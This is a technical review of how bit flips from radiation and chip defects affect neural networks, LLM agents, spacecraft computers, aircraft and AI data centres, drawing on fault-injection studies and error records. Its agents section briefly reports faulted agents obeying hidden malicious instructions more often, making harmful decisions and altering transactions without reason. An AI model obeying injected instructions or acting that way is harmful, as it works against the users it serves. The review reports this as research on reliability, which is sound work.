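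Chai and colleagues measured how the effect of a bit flip on a graphics processor depends on the bit's position, using 500 runs for each position tested. In the GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 language models, flipping the top exponent bit caused a silent error in up to about 24 per cent of runs, compared with below 1 per cent for the low bits. In one case, a flip changed a value from 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷, and the error spread through later calculations.

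Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in float16. A flip in the top exponent bit reduced one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84 to 63 per cent. Accuracy stayed above 80 per cent for flips in any other bit. They rank 8-bit integers as the most robust format, followed by float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16.

This ranking assumes one flip per run, which makes bfloat16 look worse than it is if the flips happen in memory. A random flip in a bfloat16 number is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit as a random flip in a 32-bit number, because bfloat16 has half as many bits. But a model stored in bfloat16 takes half the memory, so radiation would flip half as many of its bits. The two formats should therefore have about the same number of top-exponent flips.

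### What the early work on image networks found

In 2017, Li and colleagues injected faults into four neural networks that label pictures. They simulated an AI chip in software, linked each line of the simulator's code to a piece of hardware, and injected 3,000 faults into each latch (a small circuit that holds a bit between steps), one per run. They left out control circuits, main memory and the host processor. They counted an error as silent data corruption if it changed the network's top-ranked label.

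Number format mattered most. Some formats were fixed-point, meaning that a set number of bits represents the whole-number part. In a 32-bit format with 21 such bits, the highest is worth about a million, and 7.19 per cent of faults changed the label assigned by a network called AlexNet. In a 32-bit format with five such bits, the highest is worth 16, and the percentage was about 240 times lower. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a format with just enough range for the network's values, which requires no extra hardware.

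The effect of a fault also depended on which layer it hit. Two of the networks normalised values after their first two layers, scaling each value according to its neighbours. This shrank very large errors, so faults in those layers rarely changed the label. Faults in the last layers did more harm because those layers rank the labels directly. In one test, about 80 per cent of the wrong values that changed a label were outside the layer's normal range, so range limits can work as a remedy.

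Bit flips in a chip's buffers can do more damage than flips in its arithmetic circuits because the chip reads the same stored number many times. For one chip design, Li and colleagues calculated that flips in certain buffers could raise the overall failure rate more than a hundredfold.

Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) looked back after eight years in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* and collected results from later studies of image networks. The chance that a fault reached the output was mostly between 0.09 and 1.6 per cent, which suggests that most faults are harmless. But the studies injected faults in different places and used different number formats, so the figures are a poor guide to which network is safest.

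### Language models

Sun, Coalson and colleagues point out in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (2025) that most of the evidence for neural networks' resilience came from classifiers. A classifier gives one answer, while a language model feeds each word it writes back into the next step, so an early error can affect everything after it. Their own tests showed that a model's accuracy score could stay steady while its text got noticeably worse. Performance fell more on tasks that required complex reasoning.

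Huang and colleagues tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 tasks, running each question ten times. Averaged over the three models, one flip per run lowered accuracy by up to about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 on tasks such as writing code. These losses apply only to runs with a flip, so a satellite whose runs rarely contain one would lose far less accuracy on average.

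The effect of a fault also depends on how long it lasts. A wrong activation directly affects one step of the calculation, but a flipped weight stays wrong until the computer reloads it. When the faults began while the model was reading a programming task, wrong activations reduced the average score from 42.4 to 40.2 per cent, and wrong weights reduced it to 38.2 per cent.

Bit flips in the weights harmed a mixture-of-experts model less than a related model without experts. Flips that occurred while the models were reading a set of science questions lowered the first model's score by 0.7 points and the second's by 1.4. The mixture-of-experts model uses only 20 to 30 per cent of its experts for these questions, so many flips land in weights that are not used. This may not explain the whole difference, because the model also has about 11 times as many parameters.

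Chai and colleagues injected faults into six smaller models through the registers of a graphics processor. One bit flip led to a crash or a changed output in 21.7 per cent of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6 per cent. If the eight flips acted independently, the expected figure would be 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9 per cent, so their effects seem to be nearly independent.

Most of those failures were crashes, which tests that only change weights would have missed. Many crashes occurred because a flip changed an address. Address errors also caused 11 per cent of the 200 silent errors that the researchers traced, for example by writing a correct number to the wrong place, and wrong numbers caused the rest.

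The studies broadly agree that errors near the output are dangerous because few later steps can absorb them. Huang and colleagues saw the largest losses in the last three or four blocks of layers. Chai and colleagues found that the most sensitive part was the final step that scores each possible next word. But they also found an error rate close to 30 per cent in the first layer of one Llama model, whereas Huang and colleagues found the early layers stable in all three of their models. A developer therefore can't safely assume that the early layers of a new model need no protection.

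*GoldenTransformer* (2025) describes an experiment that flipped fraction bits in ten layers of GPT-2, with 30 random trials per layer. Only one layer showed a statistically significant rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Testing ten layers could produce one such result by chance, so comparisons between layers can easily mislead.

Findings on reasoning also differ. Sun and colleagues found it more fragile, but in tests by Chai and colleagues, some models still solved a maths problem about 60 per cent of the time after eight bit flips, while summarising got much worse. Chai's tests are weaker evidence here because they used only one question or passage for each task. A maths problem also has one final answer, which can stay correct even when the wording that leads to it changes.

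### AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Along the way, it can notice a mistake or act on one. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, ran agents 6,814 times on 218 tasks. In over 4,300 of these runs, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left the weight corrupted until the run ended.

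The experiment used two bit flips because error-correcting memory can repair one. But this memory normally detects two, so the fault would be silent only if detection was missing or had failed. The results therefore show what a damaged weight can do, but not what usually happens in a protected computer.

On a set of smart-home tasks, accuracy fell from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent, while average output length rose by 51 per cent. Across all the tests, nearly all the extra text came from runs in which the model repeated one token until it reached a limit. A simple check for repetition should catch these failures early.

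Some agents noticed that a tool call had failed and corrected it. Depending on the model, they still completed the task in 3 to 26 per cent of the runs with malformed calls. Checking the format of commands would not catch other errors, in which the agents wrote fluent text and valid commands but misread a number, changed a transaction without a good reason or sent a warning to the wrong recipient.

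Rubey and colleagues also tested whether faults made agents more likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. On average, faults made almost no difference. But one fault raised the success rate of these attacks from 31 to 43 per cent, while the agent did its normal tasks as well as before. The researchers had picked this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result shows that such faults exist but doesn't show that they are common.

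In a separate test, faults raised the rate of harmful decisions from 33.3 to 42.2 per cent in one model but lowered it slightly in two others. The rates without faults are all multiples of one eighteenth, so there may have been as few as 18 runs per model. Eighteen runs would be too few to distinguish an effect of this size from chance, and Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics.

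### How Radshield runs copies in parallel

Researchers also inject faults to test protective systems. Wang and colleagues at Columbia University, JPL and a satellite company developed Radshield, software that protects commercial processors in space. One part looks for latch-up, and the other runs each calculation three times and takes a vote on the results.

Running the three copies at once on separate cores saves time, but the cores often share a cache. If a bit flips in the cache, several cores can read the wrong value and compute the same wrong answer, which then has the majority in the vote.

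Radshield avoids this by giving the cores different pieces of the input, such as a map, at any one time. With three pieces, A, B and C, that do not overlap, the schedule could look like this:

| Round | Core 1 | Core 2 | Core 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

After each job, the core clears the data it used from the cache. If a flip damages A in round 1, only core 1 gets a wrong result for A. Cores 3 and 2 later read fresh copies and outvote it.

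Radshield finds pieces of data that overlap and keeps them out of the same round. Every job needs certain data, such as the rover's overhead picture of its surroundings. Separating those jobs would leave the cores waiting for each other, so Radshield gives each core its own copy of the shared data. By default, it copies any data that at least 1 per cent of the jobs use.

The fresh copies must come from a protected source. On a computer with error-correcting memory, this can be main memory. The rover's Snapdragon lacks such memory, so Radshield has to read them from the storage chip, which takes longer. Even then, a weak memory bit could damage two fresh copies if Linux put them on the same page.

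The programmer has to divide the calculation into jobs and label their inputs and outputs. In five test programs, this took six to nine more lines of code than a simple loop that runs the program three times.

### How well the tests support it

Wang and colleagues tested Radshield on an image-processing program like the rover's, using a phone-type processor. The program took 1,019 seconds with Radshield, including 30 seconds to clear the cache, compared with 2,514 seconds for three runs in sequence. The benefit depends on the program. A neural network used more energy with Radshield than with three sequential runs because it needed more cache clearing.

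They then flipped random bits while the program ran:

| Protection | Injections | Corrected | No effect | Visible error | Silent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Three runs in sequence | 20 | 3 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Radshield | 20 | 2 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Radshield, two bits flipped | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Seeing no silent errors in 20 injections is weak evidence that Radshield prevents them. If 14 per cent of flips still caused a silent error, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate could be almost as high as the 15 per cent seen without protection. Even if Radshield made no difference, all three silent errors would fall in the unprotected group about one time in nine. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 injections without a silent error.

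The drop in visible errors from nine to one is more convincing. However, a vote should turn errors into corrected results, and most of the change was in the "no effect" column. Wang and colleagues do not explain this, but perhaps more of the flips landed in memory that the program did not use.

More importantly, the test did not inject faults into the cache. The tool runs the program in an emulator (software that imitates another computer) that treats memory as a single pool, so the test never produced the shared-cache error that Radshield's schedule is meant to prevent. Three ordinary parallel copies without the schedule might have done just as well. The reasoning behind the schedule is sound, but this experiment did not test it.

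The evidence for the latch-up detector is stronger. The detector estimates how much current the computer should draw from its activity, such as how many instructions it completes, and compares this with the actual current. It makes the comparison only when the computer is idle, because heavy work can hide a small increase in current. During long jobs, it pauses the program for three seconds every three minutes, which adds about 2 per cent to the running time.

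In 960 hours of tests, a variable resistor drew an extra 0.07 A every half hour to imitate a latch-up. The detector caught all of these roughly 1,900 events, while fixed current limits missed 38 to 62 per cent. It also caused about one unnecessary restart every 22 hours. A resistor cannot reproduce everything a real latch-up does, so a beam test would still be useful.

Radshield's latch-up detector runs on small satellites in low orbit, but it only monitors the computer and cannot yet restart it. Wang and colleagues report that the voting system runs on Perseverance's Snapdragon processor. The rover team's account of the position fixes in February 2026 describes complete runs in sequence, so it is unclear whether Radshield was used for them.

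Neither deployment had caught a radiation error when Wang and colleagues wrote their paper. They attribute this to how little the programs had run, which is plausible, but there was still no evidence from space that Radshield corrects real errors.

It is also hard to say how many errors it should have caught. Wang and colleagues give 1.6 flips a day for the Snapdragon, but a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues gives almost the same number per million bits, which would be about 21,000 flips a day over 1.55 GiB of memory. The lower figure may therefore be a unit error, though the higher one is hard to reconcile with the two-hour search on Mars that found no upsets.

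### Why injection and beam results can disagree

An injection tool reaches only some of the parts of a chip that a beam strikes, so it can underestimate the number of errors. Suppose a beam causes 1,000 flips in a chip's buffers and ten in its control circuits. If 0.2 per cent of the buffer flips and half of the control flips change the answer, the beam test records seven errors. A tool that injects faults only into the buffers would predict two.

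Fault injection can also overestimate the number of errors. Tools that inject faults into registers target those the program is about to use, but many of the bits that particles hit hold nothing the program needs. Tests that flip single bits in a neural network's weights also count errors that error-correcting memory would have repaired.

The pattern of errors an injected fault produces also matters. Flipping a single activation doesn't reproduce the blocks of wrong numbers that particles caused in beam tests of Google's AI chips, so the researchers used beam data to tune their injection tool.

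Studies also differ in what they count as a silent error. Chai and colleagues count any changed word, even if the answer is still right, while Li and colleagues count only a change in the network's first choice.

The balance between crashes and silent errors depends heavily on the test set-up. Silent errors were much more common than crashes on Google's Coral chip, whose host computer sat outside the beam. When Chai and colleagues injected faults into a graphics processor's registers, crashes were more common than silent errors, partly because the processor also uses those registers to calculate memory addresses. A satellite's host computer would be exposed to radiation along with its AI chip, so the Coral result probably understates how often the whole system would crash.

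## Error records from spacecraft and aircraft

Fault injection shows what a flipped bit can do to a program, but engineers need records from computers in service to learn how often flips cause trouble. These records contain only the errors that someone noticed, so they undercount silent ones. Error rates are also hard to calculate from them because many spacecraft computers are switched off much of the time.

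### A hardened and a commercial board on ARGOS

The ARGOS research satellite went into orbit in February 1999 with two computers that ran side by side, one hardened and one commercial. Researchers at Stanford University and the US Naval Research Laboratory wanted to know whether software could make up for the commercial board's lack of protection. Shirvani, Saxena and colleagues, in *Fault-Tolerance Projects at Stanford CRC*, describe the set-up:

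| | Hardened board | Commercial board |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Harris RH3000, a pair that check each other | IDT 3081 |
| Memory | 2 MB, error-correcting | No error correction |
| Other error detection | In hardware | In software only |

The satellite orbited at 800 kilometres on a mission planned to last three years. Both boards were exposed to the same particle radiation at the same time, so the team could compare them without converting beam test results into error rates in orbit. The team could also upload new software to either board during the mission to test different kinds of protection.

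The programs on the commercial board used duplicated instructions, control-flow signatures and matrix checksums, among other checks. Each program's modules ran as separate tasks, so when a check failed, a main module could stop and restart the faulty one without disturbing the rest. If the upset had hit the processor, the restart was enough. If the upset had changed one of the module's instructions in memory, the module would fail again, and the software would then repair the memory before a second restart.

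To repair memory, the software had to calculate its own check bits. Hardware normally calculates them for each word separately, but this takes many steps in software because the program has to separate the bits of every word. Shirvani and colleagues instead calculated the check bits down the columns of a block of words.

Suppose a block contains the words 1011, 0110 and 1100. An exclusive-or (XOR) instruction compares two words and writes a 1 wherever their bits differ. Applying it to the first two words gives 1101, and applying it to that result and the third word gives 0001. Each bit of 0001 is 1 if its column has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, so two instructions check all four columns. If the second word later changes to 0010, the same calculation gives 0101, which differs from 0001 in the second bit, so the second column contains an error.

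ARGOS used a Hamming code, which could also locate an error within its column. Each block had 64 words of 32 bits, plus eight check words that added 12.5 per cent to the memory needed. The code could repair two flips in one word, because they fall in different columns, but not two flips in the same column of a block. The team therefore interleaved four blocks so that neighbouring words belonged to different blocks.

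The board scrubbed its memory only at intervals, so a damaged instruction could run between scrubs. The team relied on the duplicated instructions and signatures to catch the resulting errors. A programmer could request protection for a particular block of changing data, but then had to manage every change to it.

*The NRL Program in X-ray Navigation* (2017) summarises the outcome in two sentences and leaves the detailed results to earlier papers. It reports that the commercial processor achieved "tolerable performance" with the software checks, and that the hardened one "was not completely immune to faults". The first finding supports the idea behind the rover's checks, although what counts as tolerable depends on the job. A restart that loses an hour of data can be acceptable in an experiment but not during a landing. The second finding shows that a hardened computer can also have faults,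 so it is not a perfect reference for checking another computer's results.

### Voting computers in flight

The Space Shuttle carried five identical computers. During launch and landing, four of them ran the same software and compared results. Each also sent its own commands to the hydraulic actuators that moved the control surfaces, so three working computers could physically overpower a faulty one. A different company wrote the software for the fifth computer, to protect against a bug shared by the other four.

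In 135 missions, no Shuttle crew had to switch to the fifth computer. That computer delayed the first launch by two days in April 1981, when a timing error kept it from synchronising with the others. In December 1983, two computers failed a few hours before a scheduled landing. The crew restarted one of them, and the Shuttle landed safely about eight hours late. This is good evidence that spare computers protect a crew from hardware failures, but it provides little evidence about silent errors, because the crew knew that the computers had failed.

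NASA's Orion spacecraft, built to take astronauts around the Moon, has four flight control modules. According to A Learning Day's blog post *Artemis II fault tolerance* (2026), a module that misses a strict deadline goes silent, resets and resynchronises with the others. The memory stores everything three times and corrects single-bit errors whenever a program reads it. The network cards compare two copies of all traffic and send nothing if the copies differ. The spacecraft also has three copies of the network itself.

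If two of Orion's modules detect their own faults and go silent, the other two can keep running, whereas in a system of three voting computers, two that fail in the same way outvote the working one. But going silent depends on the module detecting its fault, and a module that returns a wrong answer on time would not miss its deadline. Orion therefore needs the comparisons in its memory and network as well as the deadlines. The blog post covers only the design and doesn't report how many errors the system has caught in flight.

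The European satellite Gaia mapped the stars from well beyond Earth's magnetic field. Its computer has three commercial PowerPC processors that vote on their results, surrounded by hardened parts. In a paper written with Airbus and the European Space Agency, the computer's maker, DDC, compared the upsets recorded in orbit with results from ground tests. The computer detected and corrected all the reported errors and kept working through several periods of severe space weather.

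This is stronger evidence than a short demonstration because the computer was doing real work in deep space. However, DDC has an interest in the result, and "all the reported errors" leaves out any that the computer failed to detect. A log of corrected errors can show that the protection was needed and often worked, but to measure the share of errors that got past it, someone would have to check the computer's output independently, as engineers do in a beam test.

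Voting does not prevent latch-up. Wang and colleagues say latch-up damaged several commercial computers on one of their small satellites and left the satellite useless.

### Predictions for the rover's Snapdragon

Simulated error rates for the rover's two types of processor can be compared with the errors that happened on Mars. The first difficulty with the Snapdragon 801 is that papers by overlapping teams give five different predictions.

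Three of the five figures are the daily totals of 4,313, about 10 and 1.6. The other two are rates per bit, one from Wang and colleagues in 2023 and one that Verma and colleagues give next to their total of 4,313. The table below converts the rates per bit into daily totals for the Snapdragon's 1.55 GiB of memory, or 13.3 billion bits. It assumes a three-minute run, the longest the rover allows.

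| Published figure | Flips a day | Flips in three minutes | Time for four flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 a day | 1.6 | 0.003 | 60 hours |
| About 10 a day | 10 | 0.02 | 9.6 hours |
| 4,313 a day | 4,313 | 9 | 80 seconds |
| 0.000001578 per bit per day | 21,000 | 44 | 16 seconds |
| 2.4962 × 10⁻¹⁰ per bit per second | 287,000 | 600 | 1.2 seconds |

About one run in 300 would contain a flip at 1.6 flips a day, and about one in 48 at 10 a day. At any of the other three rates, nearly every run would contain several flips.

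Different assumptions about radiation cannot explain all of this. The figures of 4,313 a day and 2.4962 × 10⁻¹⁰ per bit per second are for the same simulation, but they agree only if the Snapdragon has 200 million bits of memory. That is 25 megabytes, or 1.5 per cent of its actual memory.

The sea-level rate in *Shields Up!* also suggests that 1.6 a day is really the rate for a million bits. Wang and colleagues put the sea-level rate at 2.3 × 10⁻¹² flips per bit per day, which they say is 700,000 times lower than in space. Multiplying the two gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ flips per bit per day, or 1.6 a day for a million bits, which matches their 2023 figure.

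One possible explanation for the rest is that the simulations describe the static memory in caches, not the dynamic memory that makes up the 1.55 GiB. In 2000, *Cluster Computing White Paper* cited models from a Jet Propulsion Laboratory project that predicted about one upset an hour in each megabyte of a commercial processor's external cache, in low orbit or deep space. That is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ upsets per bit per day, less than twice the 2023 figure for the Snapdragon.

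At the 2023 rate, one megabyte of cache would have about 13 flips a day, close to the "around 10" that Verma and colleagues give for the chip. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the rate per bit looks reasonable while the total for main memory looks absurd.

### What the Snapdragon recorded

The two-hour search for silent corruption on Mars found none, and this result is the best check on the high figures. If the search covered the whole memory, the rate is below about 36 flips a day with 95 per cent confidence. If it covered a tenth of the memory, the limit rises to 360. A rate of 21,000 a day would be believable only if the search covered less than three megabytes.

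The team designed the June 2025 memory test to find weak bits, but it also provides a second check on the flip rate. The test monitored a gigabyte of memory for at least 35 seconds in total. At the highest rate, 287,000 flips a day, about 70 upsets would have hit that gigabyte in that time. Only two of the 15 bad addresses failed in just one of the three runs, so at most two of the errors look like isolated upsets, which rules out that rate. At 21,000 flips a day, the test should have caught about five upsets, and two is too close to five to confirm or rule out the lower rate.

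The record of failures is less precise. Verma and colleagues traced four or more anomalies to upsets. Wang and colleagues describe at least four upsets in 800 sols in their 2023 paper. In *Shields Up!*, they describe at least four crashes and also mention eight silent errors on the helicopter's commercial hardware. The helicopter and the base station each had a Snapdragon, and it is unclear which errors occurred on which. Weak bits may also have caused some of the errors.

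The number of hours that the computers were switched on matters even more. Verma and colleagues say only that the base station is not on for extended periods. Suppose it ran for an hour each sol, or 800 hours in total:

| Flips a day | Flips in 800 hours | Share that caused the four anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 53 | 1 in 13 |
| 10 | 333 | 1 in 83 |
| 4,313 | 144,000 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 21,000 | 700,000 | 1 in 175,000 |

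When Wang and colleagues flipped bits in a running image-processing program, nearly half of the flips caused a visible error. The share should be much lower across the whole memory, because much of it is idle at any moment. A share of one in 83 is plausible, but one in 36,000 would mean almost nothing in the memory mattered. The four anomalies therefore fit the lower rates better, even if the assumed hour per sol is wrong several-fold.

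Unnoticed silent errors would raise the true number of failures. The same injection test produced one silent error for every three visible ones, so four crashes would suggest one or two silent errors. The helicopter had eight reported, but the numbers are too small for the difference to mean much. Even 20 unnoticed errors would not account for a difference of several thousandfold.

### What the RAD750 recorded

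The record for the hardened RAD750 is better because its error-correcting memory counts errors automatically. The memory corrects about one error per sol. Verma and colleagues report this rate for Curiosity, which landed in 2012, while Wang and colleagues report it for Perseverance. Both rovers use the RAD750, so both reports may be true.

| Source of the RAD750 figure | Errors |
|---|---|
| Simulation | 13 a day |
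| Manufacturer's specification | 0.02 a day |
| Record on Mars | About 1 per sol |

The simulated error rate is about 13 times higher than the rate the rover recorded on Mars, and the manufacturer's is about 50 times lower. The manufacturer's specification assumes radiation at 90 per cent of the worst case in geostationary orbit, so its rate should be higher than the rover's. The manufacturer's figure may cover only the processor chip, while the rover's count includes the memory around it.

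The Martian environment explains part of the simulation's error. If the simulation assumed conditions like those for the Snapdragon, it did not account for the planet and its atmosphere blocking three-quarters of cosmic rays. Correcting for this would lower the prediction from 13 to about three. If the computer were also switched on for only a third of each sol, the prediction would fall to about one, which is what the rovers record. Shielding by the rover's body would lower it further. The rovers' count may also be slightly low, because a program sometimes overwrites a flipped bit before the memory corrects it.

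Verma and colleagues say that their estimate of about 10 flips a day for the Snapdragon "tracks with" the RAD750's one per sol. The comparison is weaker than this suggests because the Snapdragon has about 12 times as much memory. At 10 flips a day, its unhardened memory would be slightly less sensitive per bit than the hardened RAD750's. That is possible, since newer dynamic memories have tended to become harder to upset, but one would normally expect commercial memory to be more sensitive than hardened memory.

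If the simulation was wrong by the same factor for both processors, dividing 4,313 by 13.4, the exact ratio for the RAD750, gives about 320 flips a day. This estimate is crude because the two chips respond differently to the same particles, but it would be consistent with the two-hour search if the tool covered less than about a ninth of the memory.

A rate between 10 and a few hundred flips a day therefore seems most likely. At 320 a day, about half the three-minute runs would contain a flip somewhere in memory. The position program uses less than a third of that memory, so roughly one run in five would have a flip in its own data, and many of those flips would be harmless. Running the calculation twice would still work well at that rate, but if the rover still required identical results, it would have to repeat the calculation more often.

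The rover's existing equipment could narrow the range. The memory test that now runs with each position calculation records the address of every error, and an address that fails only once was probably hit by an upset. If each test monitors a gigabyte for 30 seconds, a rate of 320 upsets a day would produce one such error about every 15 tests, while 10 a day would produce one about every 480. Fifty tests without an isolated error would therefore be strong evidence against the higher rate.

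Wang and colleagues also report in their 2023 paper that an upset caused a software error on Perseverance that lost data and interrupted operations for several days. They call this evidence anecdotal. They also write that the rover has had only one radiation error affecting several bits in its "25-year lifespan", which cannot be right for a rover that landed in 2021. The figure may still be useful if it describes an older line of computers, but it does not justify assuming that the Snapdragon's memory will have only single-bit flips.

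### The Airbus A320 recall

Because aircraft fly high, far more cosmic-ray neutrons reach their computers than reach computers on the ground. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. They diverted to Tampa, and at least 15 people went to hospital.

On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt" data that the flight controls need. The company asked airlines to modify about 6,000 aircraft of the A320 family, and the European regulator ordered them to do so before the aircraft carried passengers again. The affected computer controls the elevators and ailerons, which pitch and roll the aircraft. Most aircraft needed only an earlier version of its software, which took a few hours to load, but some older ones needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft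 still needed modification.

Loading older software does not change how often particles flip a chip's bits. If it solves the problem, the older version must handle corrupted values better, perhaps by checking them against another source or replacing them sooner. Radiation may have caused the wrong value, but the newer software apparently let it reach the controls.

It is much harder to prove that radiation caused this particular dive. An upset leaves no damage in the chip for investigators to find. They can inject the suspected fault into an identical computer and compare its behaviour with the flight data, but a match would show only that a flipped bit could have caused the dive.

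The Sun's role is even less certain. No major solar particle storm was under way on 30 October, and that autumn's strong storm came on 11 November. Cosmic rays produce neutrons at cruising altitude every day, and one of those could equally have flipped the bit. The source matters for safety because airlines could avoid some solar storms by delaying or rerouting flights, but cosmic rays are always present, so only the computer's own checks can deal with the errors they cause.

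## Silent errors in AI data centres and in AI hardware sent to orbit

Spacecraft carry few computers and often switch them off, so they record few errors. Large technology companies run millions of processors continuously and can measure silent errors much more precisely. But on the ground, most of these errors come from defective chips and very few from radiation. This limits how much spacecraft designers can use the companies' methods.

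Google's engineers noticed silent data corruption in 2016 or 2017, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025). Meta published *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* in 2021, Google published its first report the same year, and Alibaba published a study of its own fleet in 2023.

### Defective chips that pass factory tests

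Manufacturers test every chip, but testing one for more than a few minutes is usually too expensive. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres turn out to be defective, while the industry expects 500 at most. Many of the defective chips crash, which reveals the fault, but about 1,000 in every million chips cause silent errors.

That figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and the newer platforms were not clearly better than the older ones. The true numbers are probably higher, because Google can count only the chips its tests detect.

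A defective chip usually works correctly for long stretches. Among AI chips that Google knew to be defective, the median chip returned one wrong result about every 1,090 hours (45 days) of checked computing. Google's proton test of Trillium, its data-centre AI chip, suggested that a healthy Trillium chip would make a silent error every 35 to 49 days in orbit. Radiation could therefore make every chip in orbit about as unreliable as a typical defective chip on Earth, where only one chip in 1,000 is that unreliable. The comparison is rough because the two tests checked different outputs and some defective chips err far more often than the median.

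Some chips pass every test when they are new and fail later. Google sent a small selection of defective chips back to their manufacturers, and 29 per cent of them failed tests they had previously passed. Mitra and colleagues call these early-life failures rather than ordinary ageing, because the chips failed long before the end of their expected lives. The manufacturers could not reproduce any fault in another 36 per cent. Google had picked these chips because they looked interesting, so the percentages may not hold for defective chips in general.

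### How operators find defective machines

Google uses several methods one after another. For one type of server, Mitra and colleagues report how many defective machines each method found that the methods above it had missed:

| Method | Defective machines found per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before the machine starts work | 479 | 12% |
| Periodic tests in service | 1,099 | 29% |
| Crash records and other warning signs | 1,886 | 49% |
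| Checks built into important software | 393 | 10% |

Nearly nine in ten of these machines were already in service when Google identified them. Any silent errors before then could have reached users.

Crash records can help find chips that corrupt data silently, because these chips often crash programs too. Google looks for processors with at least five operating system crashes within 30 days, in at least three different parts of the system's code, and with at least 80 per cent of the crashes on one core. This pattern suggests a defective core, which disturbs whatever runs on it, whereas a software bug would tend to crash the same code on any core. Later tests confirmed silent errors in over 70 per cent of the cores this rule identified.

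*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that Nvidia's diagnostic tool found only 70 per cent of the machines with silent errors in ByteDance's clusters. The company added a small training job with a known correct result, and it replays work on different machines to see where the error recurs.

Grouping the machines twice can make this kind of search faster. Suppose 64 machines stand in a grid of eight rows and eight columns. The machines in each row run the same job together, and then the machines in each column do. If row 3 and column 5 return wrong results, the faulty machine is where they cross. The search fails if the defect doesn't produce a wrong result in one of the two rounds.

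ByteDance sometimes removes a whole group of eight machines when only one or two are likely to be faulty. This leaves some good machines unused for a while, but pausing a job on 9,600 GPUs (graphics processors, which do most of the computing in AI training) to find the faulty machines would waste much more.

**Inconsistent errors.** *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports that real defects often cause inconsistent errors. The same instruction with the same inputs can return different results on the same core, depending on what the processor was doing just before. Repeating a calculation on a defective core can therefore reveal an error, which would not be possible if the core gave the same wrong answer every time.

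A simulation shows how repeating a calculation can reveal a permanent fault. In the simulated processor, one signal always indicates that a number is ready, even when it isn't. The program loads two numbers and multiplies them twice. The first multiplication starts before the right number has arrived and uses a leftover zero instead. The number has arrived by the second multiplication. If the program multiplies 6 by 7, it gets 0 and then 42, and comparing the two results reveals the fault.

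Vavelidou and colleagues built a tool that adds such comparisons to ordinary programs, and ran the modified programs on more than 3,000 Google servers known or suspected to be defective. The added comparisons found 39 per cent more defective servers than checks on the same programs' final output. Of the 100 defective servers analysed, only one produced its error when running a single instruction alone. The others produced errors only when running longer sequences of instructions or, in some cases, whole programs.

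Wu and Karri's warning that plain repetition can detect only transient faults is therefore too strong for a modern processor, but a second run on the same core can still miss errors. The tool cannot detect a defect that gives the same wrong result every time, although Vavelidou and colleagues argue that factory tests catch most such defects.

### What silent errors do to a model in training

Training a language model repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the machines run the model on some text and measure how badly it predicts the next words, a number called the loss. They then calculate the gradient, which lists the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the loss, and adjust the weights accordingly. An error in the gradient can therefore end up in the weights, which every later step builds on.

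Silent errors interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs six times in 54 days, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). These made up 1.4 per cent of all unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Google estimated that it had a silent error every week or two while training Gemini.

These counts include only errors that somebody noticed. If one in 1,000 of Meta's 16,000 GPUs was defective and each defective GPU erred every 45 days, like Google's AI chips, they would have made about 19 errors in those 54 days. This estimate mixes different companies' chips and doesn't account for defective GPUs that Meta had already removed, but it suggests that the six interruptions could easily be a minority of the errors.

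*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 37 of the 678 unexpected interruptions in a more recent Meta run, on about 32,000 GPUs, to silent errors or other numerical problems, such as results that are not valid numbers. Automatic tools handled most other kinds of failure, but the numerical problems often needed engineers, who took several hours to several days to find each cause.

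The engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers. If each server held eight GPUs, there were about 4,000 servers. Across that many, 37 random particle strikes would have had a 15 per cent chance of hitting any server more than once. This clustering is strong evidence that defects rather than radiation caused nearly all of the interruptions.

In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which server had held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Most silent errors have much less noticeable effects.

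Ma and colleagues also trained models on the 15 faulty machines where their checksum tests raised so few alarms. The cloud provider had identified these machines using stress tests and a short training run whose correct result it knew. Some had worked correctly at first and become faulty after months of use.

The researchers paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and gave both the same model and data. They also fixed the order of every operation so that two healthy machines would produce the same results to the last digit, which meant any difference had to come from a silent error.

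Error rates varied widely between machines. In one part of the calculation, the worst machine got nearly 3 per cent of the numbers wrong, while several others got none wrong. Errors came in bursts separated by long quiet periods. The largest error in the gradient was 5.1 per cent of the gradient's size.

During training from scratch, the loss on each of the 15 faulty machines stayed almost identical to the loss on its healthy partner, while the weights drifted apart. An engineer who watched only the loss would have missed the errors. On one machine, the weights did not drift for 450 steps and then began to diverge quickly.

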